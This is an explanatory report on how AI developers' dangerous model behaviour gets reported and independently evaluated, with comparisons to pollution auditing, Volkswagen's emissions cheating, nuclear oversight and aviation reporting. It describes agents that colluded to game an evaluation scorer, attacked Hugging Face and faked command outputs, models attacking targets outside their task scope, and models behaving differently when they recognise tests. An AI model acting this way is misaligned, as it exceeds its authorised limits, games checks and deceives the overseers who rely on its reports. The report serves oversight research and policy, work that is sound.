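No general US law requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models when they discover it, as CNA explained on 16 September 2026. Some broader laws may apply once certain kinds of harm have occurred. All 50 states require companies to tell people when certain personal data has leaked, and federal rules impose similar duties in health care and finance. A company that finds alarming behaviour in a test may not have to report it to anyone if no data leaked and no customer was harmed.

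Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules also require public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. As with GM's duty to notify NHTSA of defects, the deadline runs from the company's own decision. The SEC rule does not apply to developers that have no publicly traded securities.

Congress was considering several proposals in autumn 2026. One bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, including attempts by a model to evade human oversight. This would cover many incidents that SB 53 leaves out, because companies would have to report the behaviour even if it caused no injuries or enormous damage. A Senate proposal would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and would let the commerce secretary ask them for evidence that they had done so.

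Federal agencies can still investigate without a reporting law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, such as concealing known security weaknesses. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarises. The FTC does not have to show how much computing power a company used to train a model, so it avoids much of the difficulty that Kwon and Casper describe. But it has to learn of a problem before it investigates, and the incidents at these two companies were already public.

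That month, a White House task force demanded that developers immediately disclose incidents like one Anthropic had reported, in which a model it was testing filed visa applications. The task force did not say how it would enforce the demand or state a penalty for keeping an incident secret, though developers that want the government's goodwill may comply anyway. The task force also has to complete a 120-day review, which will run until at least the end of January 2027 if it began in October.

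Companies' disclosures to investors give reason to doubt that general duties can fill the gap. A study in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* of 307 AI incidents found that companies had disclosed seven of them, or about 2%, in their securities filings. The other 300 omissions were not necessarily illegal, because disclosure under securities law depends on whether an event matters to investors, and a loss of $1 million means little to the shareholders of a company with $100 billion in revenue. The same event could matter a great deal to a safety regulator, particularly if it resulted from a flaw that other developers' models shared.

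## Outside testers who depend on developers for access

The laws on incident reporting apply only once a developer has noticed an incident and judged it serious. An outside tester can find problems that the developer has missed or would rather not mention. But only the developer can supply an unreleased model, so the developer decides who tests it, for how long, and often what the tester may publish. A tester's report is therefore more independent than the developer's own submissions, but not fully independent.

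### What a tester needs

| What the tester needs | What it adds | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The unreleased model, ideally from several points in training | Evidence before anyone relies on the model | The developer |
| A version with safeguards off | What the model could do if the safeguards failed | The developer |
| Logs of training, tests and internal use | What the model did when no outsider was watching | The developer, which often also selects the logs |
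| Details of training | Why a behaviour arose and whether a fix will last | The developer |
| Conversations with staff | Which records exist and what they mean | The developer, sometimes employee by employee |
| Test questions and scoring rules | A result the developer has not shaped | Usually the tester |
| Time | A chance to follow up a first result | The contract and the developer's release schedule |
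| Freedom to publish | Evidence that regulators and the public can use | The contract, which usually lets the developer redact |

Developers put filters around their models to block dangerous requests. A tester whose request is blocked learns that the filter works, but not what the model could do if someone got past it. Testing the model's underlying abilities requires a version without the filters, which a developer has good reason to guard closely.

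Training details matter most after something has gone wrong. METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models, wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledges such an investigation could take weeks or months.

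Testers also have reason to keep their test questions secret. A developer that sees the questions could train its next model on them, and a good score would then mean little. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a set-up in which, in the words of three researchers at Google DeepMind, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The researchers expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments.

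### Government testers in Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced models, sometimes before release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both as voluntary. Under such an agreement, either body can ask for access to a model but cannot require it or delay a release. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has the legal power to evaluate models.

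In July 2025 CAISI worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Early access helped CAISI's staff understand the design, and they later tested the released version. They found two security flaws and at first thought that attackers could not use them, but after more work they demonstrated an attack that succeeded about half the time. A tester who ran out of time after the first stage would have reported that the flaws were harmless.

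AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, in a full simulation with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. It recorded how often the model attacked targets outside the scope of its task without being asked. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI's own results would not have led a reader to expect this finding. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that the simulated targets were people who maintain open-source software.

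OpenAI had written in its safety documentation that Astra was better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. It cited a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. Socket reports that Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour in that simulation, while Sol received 73. A regulator with only these results would have thought Astra, the newer model, was safer.

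Both sets of results may be right. OpenAI simulated its staff's ordinary work, where serious misbehaviour was rare for both models, while AISI examined cyber behaviour without the usual filters. Even in OpenAI's simulation, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol. AISI's figures count only the attacks a model completed, so they depend on both its willingness to attack and its skill. Sol may have attempted attacks in more than 6.3% of cases but failed to complete some of them.

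If AISI ran each model the same number of times, the smallest number of runs that fits both percentages is 48 per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than one time in a hundred, so the difference between the models is probably real. But the 29.2% rate comes from one scenario and does not predict how often Astra would attack in normal use, with its filters on.

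Realistic tests can cause incidents. In another exercise, UK AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks. OpenAI says that AISI had turned off the cyber filters and left live internet access on to approximate the conditions a human attacker would have. The instructions named the networks the models could attack and some systems they could not, but did not explain how the models could use the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol took two actions AISI had not authorised. AISI identified the gap in its instructions as a possible cause and published an account of the incident.

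### Six days inside OpenAI

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers study the incident. Two worked for METR and one for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI. Both organisations published their report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on 26 August.

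OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they collaborated, whether they hid their actions, and whether the test they were taking had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. It also chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out its agents' earlier use of unauthorised message boards and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

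The agreement excluded the questions of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes worked. A regulator would have needed those answers most to judge how urgent the problem was, because they would help show how likely another attack was and how many other models might behave the same way.

The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They started with about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and agreed to give them a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. It also supplied 1.2 million entries from the software repository that the agents had turned into a message board.

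| Subject | What the researchers could check | What they took from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Missing transcripts | They traced 100 random messages to their senders and concluded that they had the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity | A statement that nobody had redacted the transcripts; they saw no sign of redaction |
| Missing messages | With an OpenAI researcher, they looked at the repository entries left out of their data; they also searched transcripts for other channels | An estimate that this board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised messages in the repository |
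| Timing | They reconstructed when each action took place | Exact times for 20 actions, which they used to test the method |
| The model behind about 95% of the agents | They read its reasoning | An account of its purpose; they could not run it, because OpenAI had locked it away |
| Start of the period | Nothing | A statement that an agent first gained administrator access to the repository on 26 June |

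The researchers had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and worked from data that OpenAI gave them. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control to alter it. The researchers thought significant changes were unlikely but could not rule them out. At least 96 transcripts contained commands or results that the agents had faked, apparently as small experiments.

The researchers also depended on OpenAI to analyse the data. Most transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. They took no other payment. Sol also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. It made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, and its summaries often repeated the agent's own account of events. The researchers found no instance of Sol lying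 to them but were not confident they would have caught one.

The investigation still produced new information. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Earlier accounts had suggested one or two agents, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI had already publicly discussed the message board at a security conference, but SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* credits the outside report with new details of how the agents communicated. The researchers also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Many agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat.

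OpenAI published its own report, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. OpenAI acknowledged in it that the outside assessment had informed its analysis, so agreement between the two reports is not independent confirmation. The outside researchers did not see OpenAI's report beforehand or check its claims.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. It also withheld some context about how the main model was trained and used. The researchers could say whether a redaction mattered to their conclusions, and stated that none did except where noted in the text.

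In a footnote to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls on drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. But a tester that needs the firm's permission for future access has a reason to be gentle, even when the firm isn't paying. A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report wanted the kind of access that US accident investigators at the NTSB have, with legislation to compel it after severe incidents.

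### When the model can tell it is being tested

Even unlimited access would not help much if a model behaved differently under test. Suppose it recognises a share *a* of tests. It misbehaves at rate *t* when it recognises one and at rate *q* when it believes the situation is real. The tester will observe a rate of

*at* + (1 − *a*)*q*.

If the model recognises 90% of tests as tests, never misbehaves in those, and misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise, the tester will observe a misbehaviour rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate. The developer's own tests would produce the same result, so the developer doesn't know the true rate either and isn't concealing it.

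The problem is real, although the numbers are invented. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that earlier joint research with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. OpenAI lists this awareness as a limitation of its alignment results for Astra.

Logs of real work offer a partial remedy, because they record what a model did when there was no test to recognise. A model's written reasoning can also help. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew a scorer would judge them and focused on deceiving it. They assumed the scorer would not look at their reasoning, so they described their plans openly there, and the investigators could read them. A model that expected people to read its reasoning might be less candid.

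Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it was very difficult to make sure test results hold outside the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said evaluations were becoming less accurate as systems grew more complex.

### When the answer depends on scoring

METR often expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on a choice about how to score the same test runs. If a law had applied to models with a horizon above 40 hours, that choice could have determined whether it covered Sol.

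The more slowly a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, the more a change in scoring moves its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. As a simplified example, suppose a model completes 60% of eight-hour tasks, and its success rate falls by five percentage points each time the tasks double in length. It reaches 50% after two doublings, so its horizon is 32 hours. A stricter scoring rule that lowers the success rate by ten points at every length reduces the horizon to eight hours, and a more generous rule that adds ten points raises it to 128 hours.

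More access to Sol would not have shown which rule was right. The tester usually chooses the rule, so it should publish the result under each reasonable one.

### Audits with stated levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular audits that would use non-public information to verify developers' safety claims. It argues that publishing more information is not enough, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits.

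Its main device is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

- Level 1 is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier developers. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- Level 2 gives auditors more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
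- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

On this scale, the Hugging Face investigation looks closer to Level 1 than to Level 2. It had unusually rich data but covered one incident, used records that OpenAI supplied and left the company's safety practices out of scope. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came nearer to the company-wide approach. METR assessed whether developers' internal agents could operate without human knowledge or permission, and it designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals rather than before each release. But METR also used models and information that the participating companies chose to share.

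The proposal addresses several of the problems above. Auditors could interview staff and inspect training processes and governance records. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties, and standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Findings would lapse when their assumptions no longer held, which suits models that developers change every day. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

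Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain business from such a system. Regulators should remember this when judging how many audits are necessary, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. The paper also doesn't settle how auditors should be paid, but it calls for alternatives that would make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

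### What became of the embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that evaluators there would also have "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed a White House accord that includes a commitment to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. All these commitments are voluntary.

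OpenAI ran a small pilot from 21 July to 11 August, in which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test its system for monitoring AI agents. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the two could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and their company-issued devices never left the building. The researchers found several new weaknesses, which OpenAI says it has fixed, although they have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public got a broad summary. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

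Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty is an AI business owned by Accenture, a consultancy that also runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing against such commercial ties. By mid-October, Anthropic had given six METR researchers employee-level access, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted there, welcomed the step but said six people could not audit a frontier developer and would struggle just to keep up with the reading.

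On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on the terms that the newsletter writer thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Organisation | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | May publish what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or other evidence establishes it |
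| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards successful results | Covers one run, though METR had proposed a broad survey |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Lasts six weeks; may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

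OpenAI is providing some valuable access, including to unreleased models, training data and records of flagged behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run. Apollo can publicly explain how redactions affected its conclusions, and OpenAI is not allowed to ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

The four assessors have less access to OpenAI than its employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to interview staff. She was speaking to Boise State Public Radio for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees it had not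 approved in advance.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI can also approve the members of the research teams. The magazine is not a neutral critic, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of its case. Thezvi welcomed the agreements but noted that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which may be the more important criticism for a regulator. The firm's conduct therefore remains largely unexamined, and it is what outsiders can least easily discover by testing a model.

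Staff may also be wary of speaking freely to outside evaluators. That autumn OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this, but even if it is right, the dispute could make other employees more cautious.

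If Apollo's four months began with the announcement, its team will finish in mid-March 2027. By December 2026, both companies had let evaluators in, but it was too early to tell what the longer placements would reveal.

### Why developers limit access

Developers' main commercial worry is that evaluators could pass trade secrets to a rival, since the same few organisations work for several companies. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the safeguards under discussion in October included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Having employees watch would make it harder for staff to talk candidly. The bar on working at two developers at once seems reasonable for individuals, though it would be a serious constraint in a field with so few experts.

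Sources told Reuters that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, despite having endorsed editorial independence the month before. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

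Security is a stronger reason for limits. A model without safeguards could do serious harm if someone stole it, and AISI's incident shows that even a careful government tester can lose control of an experiment. OpenAI had denied both its own researchers and outsiders access to the main model in the Hugging Face attack. These risks justify requiring evaluators to work under supervision on the developer's premises, but they are a poor reason to stop them from reading old safety reports there.

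Outside testing also takes up the time of developers' employees. During the Hugging Face investigation, nine OpenAI researchers answered questions in some depth while the company was still running its own inquiry, and others assembled data. OpenAI said it could not recover exact timestamps for every action with the time and computing power available. This burden would be heavier for small companies than for OpenAI, and an agreed list of records to keep would reduce it for everyone.

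To judge a risk, a tester may need the information that a developer most wants to protect. Details of how OpenAI trained the main model in the Hugging Face attack, for example, could help a competitor but could also explain why its agents behaved as they did. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the most sensitive material to a few auditors on site under strict confidentiality. The public would read a redacted report, while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full one. Trade secrets justify keeping a passage from competitors, but a regulator bound by confidentiality could read it without revealing it to them.

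## Remedies that have been tried and measured

OpenAI did not pay the researchers who studied its agents, but they still worried about losing future access. In many industries, firms choose and pay their own auditors, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how badly this distorts the information the regulator receives.

### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996 Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a certified private firm. Auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator withdraw the certificate of a firm that filed false reports. But plants paid their auditors about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average,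 while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a trial of a different system, which they ran with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. It covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half of them, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

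1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

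Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would comply with the law without arousing suspicion.

The next table combines data on eight pollutants. The last two rows are calculated from the trial's figures, assuming that auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation.

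| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |
| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit really was | 66% | 92% |

Under the old system, the regulator learned very little from an auditor's favourable report, which raised the probability that a reading was within the limit from 56% to only 66%. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations where the new rules applied, so better auditors don't explain the change.

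About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mostly because of cleaner waste water. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants.) The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, since capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

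The main objection is that the trial tested the four changes as a package, so it doesn't show which one a government should adopt. There is some evidence for accuracy pay, because auditors under the new system reported markedly higher pollution as soon as that pay began. But the researchers expect the parts to work poorly alone. Auditors gain customers from a reputation for leniency unless they are assigned at random, and a plant can bribe its assigned auditor if no one repeats the measurements. A regulator must also be willing to act on the results. Gujarat's regulator had cut off the water or power of about a tenth of these plants in the year before the trial.

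### Do AI developers' auditors have the same incentives?

None of the four features appears to have been standard for AI developers by late 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own embedded evaluators. The White House accord is voluntary, so either company could still legally replace an auditor whose findings it disliked. In Gujarat, false reports were common even though audits were compulsory.

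The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, includes independent audits of advanced AI developers, according to Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*. Gujarat's experience suggests that lawmakers should worry at least as much about who selects and pays the auditors as about how often they audit.

The oversight body that Brundage and colleagues propose could remove bad auditors. Gujarat's regulator had the same power, so that power may not be enough by itself. The regulator also needs a way to learn which auditors are wrong, which the engineering colleges provided in Gujarat.

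Competition between auditors could make the problem worse. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers that opt in. These bodies would compete on cost and verification methods, among other things. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom and argues reasonably that competition would encourage better methods. But Gujarat's auditors also competed on price, and many offered cheap, favourable reports.

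Copying the trial exactly would be difficult because only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and some have ties to a rival developer, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. A regulator could still pick the evaluator from a short list of acceptable ones. Alternatively, the developer could pick the evaluator and the regulator could assign a second team to repeat part of the work.

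The second team would need an agreed method of measurement. Engineers agree on how to measure particles in a chimney, but METR's time horizons can vary widely depending on the scoring rule. Paying for accuracy on results like that would penalize honest disagreement. It would work better for simpler facts, such as how many test runs a developer did or whether it kept the logs it said it kept.

### Measuring Volkswagen's emissions on the road

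Independent measurement avoids the auditor's conflict of interest. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to fit portable instruments to three diesel cars and drive them on American roads. The engineers reported in May 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, although both cars had passed laboratory tests. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the road.

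Volkswagen had written software that detected the official test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and the air pressure, and switched on the full emission controls only when these matched a laboratory run. The cars would therefore have kept passing laboratory tests of the same kind, however many were run. Evaluators face the same difficulty with an AI model that can detect when it is being tested, except that Volkswagen's engineers had designed the behaviour.

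Volkswagen did not admit to the software until 3 September 2015, almost 16 months after the university published its results. The EPA's notice of violation, issued later that month, explains most of the delay. The company had told the EPA and California's air regulator that technical faults and unusual driving conditions were to blame. In December 2014 it began a recall that it said would fix the problem. California's engineers retested the cars, found little improvement, and then checked the company's explanations, none of which fitted the readings.

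The regulators therefore learned from the road tests that emissions were high, but not why. High readings from two cars could have meant worn parts, bad calibration or deliberate cheating, which call for very different responses. Volkswagen had the software and knew which explanation was true. The recognition lag continued because the firm gave false explanations for evidence that the regulators had obtained independently.

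Volkswagen confessed after it became clear that the regulators would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. Until then, the company could delay with little harm to itself, while the regulators had to rule out each excuse in turn. Refusing approval shifted the burden to Volkswagen, because every week without an answer kept its new cars off the market. California's power over Cruise's permits had a similar effect.

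Unlike an AI model that a developer uses only internally, a Jetta was available to anyone. Even so, having the car was not enough to explain the readings. Outside measurements would be more useful in both industries if a rule required the firm to explain them by a deadline and penalized it for missing that deadline.

### Local scrutiny of French nuclear plants

France has tried to improve firms' own reports by having more people read them. Since 2006 every *département* (a unit of local government) with a nuclear plant has had to fund a local commission to monitor the plant. Elected officials make up at least half of each commission, alongside environmental groups, plant workers' unions and local experts. The commission meets the plant's managers at least twice a year and receives an account of its safety events. If it has the money, it can also hire scientists, for example to measure radioactivity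 in nearby streams, and publicise what they find.

The commissions can't fine anyone. Managers must report events that meet the national safety authority's criteria, but they have some room to decide whether an event qualifies. A better-funded commission might make managers more careful about safety, more honest in their reports, or both. *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety* (Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque, 2017) uses 234 yearly records from 50 reactors between 2008 and 2015 to try to separate these effects.

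To estimate the effect of commission budgets, the study used the *départements'* errors in forecasting their own revenue. These errors affected what the *départements* could spend on commissions two years later, but were presumably unrelated to how well operators ran their reactors. Comparing budgets directly would mislead, because a *département* may give more money to the commission at a troublesome plant.

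In the study's main estimate, an extra €2,000 a year for a commission led to about 0.9% more reported events. Reactors reported about 13 events a year on average, and the study estimates 0.057 more for each extra €1,000. This estimate does not adjust for fixed differences between individual reactors. Adjusting for them more than doubles the estimated effect but makes it less certain, and it is then statistically significant only by a loose standard.

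As with NHTSA's crash counts, an increase in reports does not necessarily mean that safety has declined. The hypothetical plant below has 20 events a year and reports 60% of them.

| | Events | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| Managers report more honestly | 20 | 75% | 15 |
| They also run the plant more safely | 16 | 75% | 12 |

The regulator would see a worrying increase in the second row and no change in the third, although the plant has improved in both. The study therefore examined events that managers cannot hide, such as automatic shutdowns, which stop the reactor's electricity output. If better-funded commissions had made plants safer, these shutdowns should have become rarer, but their frequency did not change significantly. Neither did the amount of electricity lost to breakdowns and unplanned maintenance.

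Not all the evidence suggests that safety stayed the same. Emergency uses of the reactors' safeguard systems, which are also hard to hide, fell significantly. The authors call the effect small, but reactors had only about 0.2 such events a year, so the estimate implies a fall of 13% for every extra €1,000. At that rate, less than €8,000 would eliminate them. The fall seems more likely to be chance variation in a small set of rare events.

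The result on reporting also deserves some caution. Before any adjustment, reactors with the richest commissions reported 10.6 events a year, while those with the poorest reported 13.5. *Fostering nuclear safety through local monitoring*, an earlier conference summary by Bizet, reported that larger budgets led to significantly fewer reports. However, *Comment on "Fostering nuclear safety through local monitoring"*, by Chabé-Ferret (2017), discussed a version that used the number of Green party candidates instead of forecasting errors and still found a small improvement in reporting. *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance*, a later paper by Bizet, Bonev and Leveque with records going back to 1978, again found significantly better compliance and little or no direct effect on safety.

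The commissions may still be useful even if they don't make the plants safer. EDF runs all of France's reactors, and many share a design, so an event that one plant reports can reveal a weakness in others. A comparison between plants wouldn't show that benefit. But the commissions work mostly from documents that managers give them, and only the measurements they fund themselves are independent evidence.

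Direct inspection may influence safety more, though distance seems to weaken it. In *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen found that US nuclear plants further from the regulator's regional office had more safety incidents and staff who were less well trained for emergencies, even though government inspectors work at every plant each day. Remote plants may differ in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide.

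### Leniency towards firms that report promptly

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, argued that AI policy should above all encourage rapid disclosure. "The worst scenario would be for companies to try to hide the vulnerabilities," he told Buie-Moltz, for fear that a report would automatically bring punishment or a shutdown. His colleague Chris Parker compared the problem to product recalls, where firms need a reason to come forward and a credible penalty if they don't. Cho and colleagues' model of car defects supports Laseter's worry, since publicity alone could make concealment cheaper than disclosure.

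The usual reply is that a firm which escapes punishment by confessing will take fewer precautions. Bizet and colleagues offer a model that shows both effects. A manager decides how many events to allow, given that preventing them costs money, and what share of them to report. Each reported event brings a sanction *s*, such as a fine or the cost of repairs. Unreported events bring a penalty if an audit uncovers them, and *k* is the chance of an audit multiplied by the penalty per event. As a simple case, suppose the manager notices every event and an audit is equally likely to uncover any share of them, from none to all. The manager then does best to report a share of

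1 − *s*/*k*,

and each event costs the firm, on average,

*s* − *s*²/(2*k*).

The higher that cost, the more the firm gains by preventing events. The table applies the formulas to some invented amounts.

| Policy | *s* | *k* | Share reported | Average cost per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 100 | 50% | 37.5 |
| Halve the sanction for reported events | 25 | 100 | 75% | 21.9 |
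| Double the expected penalty for concealment | 50 | 200 | 75% | 43.8 |
| Do both | 25 | 200 | 87.5% | 23.4 |

Leniency and tougher penalties improve reporting equally here, but leniency cuts the firm's incentive to prevent events by over 40%, while tougher penalties strengthen it. A regulator that grants immunity can limit this loss by waiving the fine but still making the firm pay for repairs, which keeps *s* well above zero. The model leaves out an important benefit of leniency, which is that an early report lets the regulator and other firms prevent further harm. When a hazard is new, that benefit may outweigh some lost deterrence.

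Aviation has used such bargains for decades. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain, but their warning never reached the airline whose plane crashed. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, then handed it to NASA the following year because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

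NASA collects voluntary safety reports from people in aviation and removes names before sharing them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA can still record the violation. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and a pilot who has committed another violation in the previous five years cannot use it. NASA has received well over a million reports. This is good evidence that confidentiality and leniency produce information, but not that they reduce crashes, because many other things made flying safer while the program was running. NASA also warns that voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is.

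Leniency for companies has a more mixed record than the programme's protection for individuals. The FAA has a separate scheme under which an airline can avoid a fine by disclosing a violation and stopping it at once. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed compulsory checks for cracks on 46 aircraft. It kept flying them for about another week, but an FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure without enforcing the requirement to stop at once. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and in 2008 the agency proposed a $10.2 million fine. The Department of Transportation's inspector general blamed an overly collaborative relationship between the FAA office and the airline.

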